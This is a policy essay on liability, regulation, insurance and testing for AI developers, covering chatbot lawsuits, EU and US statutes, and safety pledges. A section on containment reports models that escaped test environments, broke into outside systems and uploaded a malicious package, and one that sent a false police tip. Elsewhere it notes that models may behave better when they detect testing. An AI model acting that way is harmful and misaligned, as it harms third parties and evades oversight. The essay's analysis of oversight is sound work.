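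Ohio's law gives a business a defence to negligence claims over stolen data if it can show that it had a written security programme that followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's. Utah and several other states have passed similar laws, while Connecticut protects such businesses only from punitive damages, which courts award to punish serious misconduct. These laws fit the adoption test because a business without a programme remains fully liable. Nobody seems to have measured whether they led more businesses to adopt security programmes. The effect may be small, because people whose data is stolen often struggle to prove a loss, so businesses already had little liability to avoid, and the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. Banks' immunity for reporting suspicions probably has a larger effect because banks must report them and face heavy fines if they don't.

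### When to rely on liability, and when on regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal publication 1984).

| Ground | Liability is better if | Regulation is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Firms understand their risks and precautions better than officials do | Officials can gather knowledge that no single firm has |
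| Ability to pay | Firms could pay for the worst harm they might do | The harm could exceed a firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who harmed them and can afford to sue | The harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, since courts act only after one | Inspections are cheap, or lawsuits would be very numerous |

Liability can give a firm far too little reason to take precautions when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a firm with assets of $10 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $300,000 precaution that halved the chance would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than $10 million, so the precaution would save it only $50,000 and it won't pay for it. If half the victims never sue, the saving may be smaller still. Unpaid claims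 can also shift to other firms. After Vitek went bankrupt, patients turned to a supplier that had not designed the implant.

Table saws look well suited to liability on most of these grounds. The manufacturers were solvent and knew their product, and a person who loses a finger knows which saw did it. Yet about 150 lawsuits had not persuaded the major companies to adopt SawStop by 2013. The third ground probably explains much of this. Mother Jones reported that table saws had cut off tens of thousands of fingers in a decade, so, roughly, fewer than one injury in a hundred led to a lawsuit over the missing device. Many victims presumably blamed themselves, just as the jury found Osorio 35% at fault.

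In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation generally works better than using either alone. In his model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so its standard is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability is too weak because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay damages. With both in place, the regulator can set a moderate minimum that stops the worst neglect and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the more dangerous firms take further precautions.

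That division of labour fails if obeying the minimum is a complete defence, because the dangerous firms then have no reason to go beyond it. If courts give compliance no weight, firms may spend too much on safety because they fear unpredictable juries. Texas has a rule in between for products that meet a mandatory federal safety standard. The court presumes the manufacturer is not liable, but the injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to tell the regulator what it knows about the danger, including what it learns after the standard takes effect.

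## Apply liability to AI developers

An AI developer's liability for leaving out a safety measure depends on where the injured person sues. The EU has rewritten its product law to cover software, while American judges are working out whether older law covers chatbots.

### Europe counts software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new one covers software and AI systems, but not free open-source software supplied outside any business.

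The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard when the evidence is on the developer's computers, so a court can order the company to disclose it. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Breaking a safety statute can therefore expose a developer to private lawsuits as well as a fine.

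The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or a business's lost profits. It may not cover bad advice either, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that harmful advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. A family suing over a chatbot would probably have to argue that the program's design was defective, not the words it produced.

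In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a biased program must therefore rely on national law, which differs among the 27 member states.

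### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Character.AI had argued that its chatbot was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. The judge treated it as a product because Garcia's complaint was about specific design features, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

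The companies also argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The judge was not ready to accept this, because they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, should count as speech (Brittain 2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

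OpenAI now faces most of the litigation. In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say the chatbot reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI released it without adequate tests. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Later suits involve other kinds of harm. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medicine.

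The rulings against OpenAI have been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI wanted the court to defer to a state case about the mother's death, but the judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot is defective.

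Three questions will decide many of these cases:

- **Is a chatbot a product?** OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. Courts split on the same question over social media. One California court dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court examined the platforms feature by feature.
- **Does Section 230 apply?** Its immunity covers what users write, but a chatbot's developer arguably helps to create the chatbot's answers. The Garcia ruling did not address the point, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that her lawyers had avoided Section 230 by attacking the design and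 not the content.
- **Could the developer have foreseen the harm?** OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued later in October. The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. They cite, among other examples, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If the states win, breaking a safety pledge may count as deceiving consumers.

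### Whether safety tests become evidence

Some developers may hesitate to publish a bad test result because a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. This worry has some support. In their complaints, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa's suit also has a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. But these are only allegations, and no case appears to show a developer losing because it published a safety test.

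Keeping quiet has legal risks too. The same complaints accuse OpenAI of testing too little and rushing its releases. Their main charge is deception, and it's hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger it announced, so honestly reporting a bad result might help the defence. The legal risk is greater for a company that publishes a bad result and then releases the model unchanged.

Safety work has helped OpenAI defend one lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company in a libel suit that radio host Mark Walters brought over a false accusation ChatGPT had generated about him. The judge's reasons included OpenAI's warnings to users about errors and its efforts to reduce them.

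Internal records are probably a bigger worry than published ones. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. A company that didn't monitor conversations would have no such record. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability.

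The rule on later repairs gives developers some protection. Character.AI has since banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, and in a federal court a plaintiff generally could not use the ban to prove that the earlier design was defective. Legislators could go further by copying the 2005 law on medical errors, which would keep a developer's analysis of what went wrong out of most lawsuits but leave chat logs and raw test results available to victims.

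### What new liability does to safety spending

If courts do make developers pay, the effect on safety is not entirely obvious. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, a supplier provides an AI model to competing businesses, and only the businesses pay for accidents. An extension makes the supplier liable too. The supplier then has a stake in how careful its customers are, so the two sides bargain over the customer's safety spending as well as the access fee.

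The amount of safety training in the model depends on one product:

**(1 − *a* − *w*) × *b***

Prices are scaled so that 1 is the most any consumer would pay. Each sale has three costs: *w* for computing, *b* for accidents that more safety training can reduce, and *a* for everything else, including accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The first bracket determines how much the businesses sell, and so how much they gain from making each sale cheaper.

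New liability raises *b*, which makes safety training more worthwhile. It also raises *a*, which reduces the sales and profits that pay for training. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that doubling the training data halves preventable accidents. Under that assumption, training rises with the square root of the product.

| Change | 1 − *a* − *w* | *b* | Product | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
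| Before | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | |
| New liability, mainly for preventable accidents | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.0147 | Up 21% |
| New liability, mainly for unpreventable accidents | 0.45 | 0.021 | 0.0095 | Down 3% |
| Existing liability split between supplier and customers | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | No change |

The fall in the third row can't get much larger within the model, because businesses use the AI only while it is cheaper than their old way of working, and the model assumes this saving is small. If liability used up the saving, they would stop using the AI.

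This gives a modest argument for negligence over strict liability, because under negligence a careful firm does not pay for accidents it could not have prevented. The opposing argument is that strict liability puts the full cost of accidents into the price, so people use a dangerous product less.

In the last row, legislators make the supplier pay part of what its customers used to pay. The supplier raises its fees to match, so profits and safety stay the same. That result assumes everyone can pay and knows the risks. If a small travel agency would go bankrupt before compensating its customers, making the supplier liable adds a payment that nobody would otherwise have made, so it increases total liability instead of splitting it.

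Subsidies for safety training avoid reducing profits, but they cost public money. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the supplier's subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit. Because the model leaves out catastrophic risks, it applies to a chatbot giving bad legal advice but not to one helping to build a weapon.

### Protection in exchange for safety measures

Several bills would limit developers' liability if they take certain safety measures. Texas has already passed a law of this kind.

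| Proposal | Condition | Protection | Support and opposition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certification by a private body that the state has approved | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | Backed by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI | Does not appear to have become law |
| Federal RISE Act, 2025 | Publishing a description of the model and its design instructions, and telling professionals its limits | Immunity for errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use the AI, except for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing | Sponsored by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican; the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a tentative endorsement | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
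| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Publishing safety and transparency reports | Immunity for disasters that the developer did not cause deliberately or recklessly | OpenAI supported it; Anthropic opposed it | Does not appear to have become law |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Finding the violation through testing, including red teaming, or through certain other reviews | A defence against penalties under that law | Passed by the legislature | In force since January 2026 |

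The Illinois bill would protect developers from claims over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. Under the adoption test, developers would publish a report because the protection rewards it. They would gain no further protection by acting on its findings, unless ignoring them would be reckless. A company with a thorough safety programme would therefore get the same immunity as one with only a polished report, even though care matters most for harms this large.

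The RISE Act's condition suits its protection better. A doctor who relies on an AI system remains responsible for the patient, and the published description helps the doctor judge when not to trust the system. In Tsoy's model, shifting liability from the supplier to its customers changes nothing if the customers understand the risk, and this bill tries to help them understand it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objected that a developer could keep its design secret by accepting liability, that the 30 days allowed for updates was too long, and that companies could abuse their right to withhold trade secrets.

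SB 813's effectiveness would have depended on how strict the certifiers were. A private certifier that competes for developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, although the state could have withdrawn its approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It also defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and it is not yet feasible.

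Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors who follow good practice, designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability. They don't recommend immunity for every developer that passes an audit. They note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. This suggests caution about such immunity, since a certificate that protected a company for a year would come to cover a product that nobody had examined.

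A smaller concession is to cut the penalty for firms that find and report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation in its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation, and victims can still sue. Texas rewards discovery but puts less weight on disclosure. Its defence applies only to that one statute. It is therefore unlikely to help OpenAI against the state's October lawsuit, which is based on consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

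Other legislators want to widen liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, shortly after parents suing Character.AI and OpenAI testified to the Senate. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question that could otherwise take years of appeals. It would let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Developers could not use contracts to escape that liability, though they could still charge more. Critics in the technology industry say the bill would slow innovation and burden small developers most. It will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

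### Harms too large for a lawsuit

Liability gives a firm too little reason to take precautions when the firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, and an AI developer could cause far more. If a company worth $500 billion had a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a $2 billion precaution that halved the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $250 million. The saving would be even smaller if managers expected the government to rescue the company.

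Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a disaster. If an AI system did $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion, the punitive award would be $1 billion. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster left it unable to pay. But juries would have to guess the probability, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional.

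Causes are also hard to prove. *Operational Agency*, by Mukherjee and Chang (2026), gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which reproduce protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue a program, and the user gave only a general, lawful instruction. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts look at the system's observable behaviour and treat its safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were.

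Since January 2026, defendants in California can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but victims must still prove what caused it. Families suing over chatbots often have the conversations as evidence. But after an attack with a biological weapon, investigators may never learn which AI model the attacker used, or whether it provided any information that isn't in textbooks. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer would have no record either.

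Finally, some harms never lead to a court ruling. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved, or each may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A catastrophe could kill the people who would have sued. Even when someone sues, a settlement can end the case before a judge rules on what the developer should have done, as in the Garcia case. State attorneys general can bring some of these cases because they don't have to wait for an injured person to come forward. But they still need a law that the company has broken, and usually some harm that has already happened.

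### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance could reduce the problem of limited assets, but it also weakens a firm's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the firm, charging riskier firms more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance makes firms safer overall only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

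Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter regulation, and American car insurers fund the body that tracked progress on the automatic braking pledge. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply superficially and hide information. Cristian Trout finds that insurers have the least to add where customers already punish unsafe products, and more to add for disasters that harm outsiders, where firms can't pay the full cost and managers tend to be overconfident.

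Trout concludes that advanced AI fits the second description but that useful insurance is unlikely to develop without a law. A broad insurance requirement would do little, because firms could buy shallow policies for routine claims. Trout prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers so that each has a reason to monitor the others. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, because the risk would then stay within the same corporate group.

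Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The argument rests on economic theory and other industries. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. In exchange, the law caps their total liability. Reactor insurers had few accidents to learn from, but they could inspect plants whose designs changed slowly, whereas insurers of AI developers would have to judge new models every few months.

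Many ordinary insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several large ones, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide such requests quickly, and to require developers that sell to the government to have explicit AI cover. With an exclusion, developers would at least know that they are uninsured, whereas a policy that doesn't mention AI can leave both sides believing that the other will pay.

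## Choose a rule for each AI safety measure

Lawsuits and insurance deal with AI harms mostly after they happen. Europe and several American states have passed statutes that apply earlier, and the main ones differ in how much safety work they require.

### What the statutes require

| Law | Must the developer take safety measures? | Must it publish a plan? | Must it report incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
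| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Yes: test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure | No | Yes, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only those in its own plan | Yes | Yes, to the state, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only those in its own plan | Yes | Yes, to the state, within 72 hours |

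General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and the AI Act's strictest duties fall on those with "systemic risk". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the EU presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a criminal might, and reduce the serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

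The Act doesn't list the tests. A 2025 code of practice gives much of the detail, and developers can follow it to show compliance, as British websites can with Ofcom's code. Meta refused to sign the EU code but must still comply with the Act.

SB 53 requires a developer with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. Because the developer writes the plan, it can choose modest commitments that are easy to keep. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that laws of this kind let the company whose conduct is in question decide which risks are tolerable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the $1.3 trillion at which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public in November 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can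 still work on short timelines*.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the government power to check what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Politics also explains why the American laws are mild. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills failed. Such a law adds little adoption at a company that already publishes a plan, but it can stop that company from giving up publishing and make others start.

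### What the pledges achieved

Before these laws, governments relied on promises. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test models before release, guard the files that contain their models, and develop ways to mark generated content. Nine more had joined by mid-2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for guarding model files was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores partly measure openness, because a company may guard its files well without disclosing it.

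At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that was easier to check, to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would say which dangerous abilities the company would look for in its models and what it would do if it found them. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR, a group that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The number had more than doubled during that year, but the EU's code and SB 53 also arrived in 2025, so some companies may have been preparing for the law.

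Publishing a framework is closer to installing a safety measure than to using it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies can also rewrite their promises. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 a group of critics accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

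The newest pledge is harder to check than Seoul's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

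Like the braking pledge, the accord has few signatories, but it has no published deadline and nobody scores the companies each year. If each company had to name its auditor and publish the auditor's main conclusions by a set date, outsiders could count how many had done so.

### Sharing threat information between laboratories

The members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some warnings. They hold back others partly because they are unsure whether the law protects warnings about the misuse of AI models, and partly because a warning mostly benefits the companies that receive it.

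Legal doubt is easy to remove. Competition authorities can issue written guidance, and Congress can add the misuse of AI models to the cyber law when it next renews it. That amendment is also the federal change with the best chance of passing. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light rules. A permission puts no burden on companies, so a president has little reason to object.

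Companies may also soon be able to send their warnings to a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for one, according to PPC Land.

The most likely failure is that companies join but mostly receive warnings rather than send them, as they did in the government's exchange for cyber warnings. Better measures than membership are how many members sent a warning in the last three months that another member acted on, and what share of those warnings came from the largest contributor.

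If most members still receive warnings without sending any after a year of clear legal cover, something other than the law is stopping them. The next step would be to require developers to report serious threats to the government, which could pass the warnings on. This would avoid forcing rivals to talk to each other, and it would give developers a reporting duty like the one that already gives banks a reason to share.

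### Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

Large developers already test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Outside testing is harder to get, mainly because it takes time. In this invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, a 30-day outside test costs 2 and saves the company 15 in lawsuits and embarrassment:

| | The company waits alone | Every company waits |
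|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and embarrassment avoided | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of the test | -2 | -2 |
| Sales lost during the wait | -40 | -10 |
| Net | -27 | +3 |

No company would wait by itself, but every company would be better off if all of them had to wait. Requiring all of them to wait removes this first-mover problem. If the test saved the company less than 12, a penalty would have to make up the difference.

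So far the US government has asked for companies' consent. The June order sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land reports that the signed version cut the review period from the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, after companies and investors objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing event in May because he feared the earlier text would make America lose its lead over China. Going by the example, companies would resist the longer wait if they expected a rival to skip the review.

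A duty to have models tested achieves little without enough competent testers, as Ofcom found with its power to require accredited scanning tools. California has started with the testers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system to certify independent bodies that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. In 2025 SB 813 began as an offer of legal protection to certified developers, but Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents it as a framework for the certifying bodies. A California State Assembly analysis describes two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal minimum and a stricter one for developers that go well beyond it.

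The test could easily become a formality, because each developer pays its own auditor and can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent this, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They also want the leading companies to move soon to a second level of audit, in which the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Another weakness is that some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in use.

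The number to watch is the miss rate:

**dangers found after release / (dangers found before release + dangers found after release)**

If testers find 18 dangerous behaviours in a model before release and outsiders find 2 more in the next six months, the miss rate is 10%. A low rate means little if nobody looks for problems after release, so regulators need a working system of incident reports to use it. A second useful number is how often a test delayed or changed a release. If an auditor has passed 50 models without delaying or changing any release, the regulator should test a few of them again.

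### Labels on generated content

The EU's duty to mark generated content has already overcome the commercial obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic now mark their models' text. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. This performance standard sets no numerical threshold, so a company can comply with a weak mark if nobody has a better one.

The remaining obstacles are that labels are technically weak and that other companies can remove them. A website that strips the label from a picture on upload undoes the work of the company that attached it. The website gains almost nothing from this, so a simple ban should be enough. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 forbids large platforms from knowingly removing such labels and requires them to show users the information the labels contain.

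Suppose that 90% of generated pictures carry a label, websites keep it on 60% of those, and 30% of viewers notice it. Viewers would then notice a label in only 16% of views of generated pictures, even though almost all of the pictures had one at first.

People who want to deceive will also avoid labels. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can usually switch off the marking, and a viewer who is used to seeing labels may then trust a fake because it has none. This harm could grow as labels become more common among honest companies.

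The number to follow is the share of generated items that a detector still recognises after ordinary editing and uploading, at a fixed rate of false alarms. OpenAI's text detector does badly on this measure, because it misses most marked passages once someone has changed a quarter of the words. A regulator could publish this figure each year for every developer and large website, and raise the legal minimum as the best performers improve. If the figure stays low for several years, a stricter duty on developers won't help, and the money would be better spent on proving that genuine recordings are genuine, for example with cameras that sign each photograph.

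### Containing models under test

In 2026 several developers discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino. The Governor of California's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

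Anthropic explained its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They discounted evidence that the environment was real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

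No law stops a developer from isolating its tests from the internet, so a law permitting it would change nothing. Developers have less reason to isolate tests because a model's break-ins mostly harm other people. Isolation also takes work, because a model needs something realistic to attack, and building a convincing copy of the internet is harder than connecting to the real one.

Existing law gives developers only a weak incentive to adopt safety measures. Skipping a cheap network check before a hacking test looks negligent under the Hand formula, but most of the known damage has been small, so few victims would gain much by suing. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who meant to break in, and the testers did not mean to.

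SB 53 may not require reporting these incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model files and loss of control if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition doesn't seem to cover a model that breaks into a company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. The state's November report recommends wider incident reporting.

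In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such tests. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. If the lawyers are right, other laws would govern a break-in by an unreleased model.

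The better reply to the lawyers' argument is that Article 55 makes developers deal with systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusion for everything that happens before release. A weaker reply is that hacking a company counts as testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that definition well. The lawyers' argument is also weaker for models that were already on sale when the developer tested them, because the exclusion ends at release. A court may take years to settle this. A legislature could settle it in one sentence, by applying a containment duty to every test in which a model can use a network, whether or not the model is on sale.

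Containment suits a performance standard unusually well because the required result is easy to state. A model under test must not reach anyone else's system without the owner's consent. Developers could meet this standard by disconnecting the test, building a simulated network or monitoring every connection. The rule should also require them to tell the affected owner and a regulator within a few days of a breach. California's report goes further, proposing that companies have verified plans for shutting down a dangerous model and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown.

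A developer could report fewer escapes by looking for them less carefully. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune. The time between an escape and its discovery is as important as the number of escapes. An inspector could measure it by placing a decoy server just outside a test environment, arranging for a model to contact it, and timing how long the developer takes to notice. The inspector should also count the hacking tests that developers run, since a strict rule might lead some developers to stop looking for dangerous skills.

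### The dispute over compulsory tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go much further than SB 53. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside each company
- limits on using AI to build its own successors without human direction
- control over the pace at which the most advanced models improve

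Amodei also makes a case for voluntary action. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that engineers can see and care about. But Amodei gives no figures and still concludes that a law is needed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. Sacks also said fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Some people who want regulation share his suspicion of capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*,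 calls Trump foolish for opposing any rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

The charge has some merit because tests have a large fixed cost. A $5 million test would take 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. In October Sacks attacked a bill, reportedly drafted by Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as advanced. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the objection that this threshold would eventually cover most start-ups.

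The arithmetic supports Sacks here. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $17 million in five years and $3 million in ten. *California SB 53* (2025) limits the problem by adding a revenue test, but the legislature warns in its findings that models from smaller developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. A better answer is to keep small companies that build dangerous models under the duty and pay for their tests.

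Amodei's commercial interest doesn't settle whether the tests are worth having. Carmakers lobbied for seat belt laws hoping to avoid fitting airbags, and the laws saved thousands of lives. Who writes the standards and chooses the testers matters more. California's November report recommends that the state set the minimum standards, which would take that power away from the companies.

People who have no objection to Anthropic raise a different concern. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting too long may leave society exposed. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots tell people and missed models that break into computers by themselves.

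Performance standards reduce this risk because they can outlast a particular method. For misuse filters, a law could require that a skilled team be unable to get weapons instructions out of a model in 100 hours. The developer would choose how to meet the standard, and the law could let the regulator raise the number of hours. The standard would need such adjustments because attackers also use AI and may do in one hour what once took a hundred.

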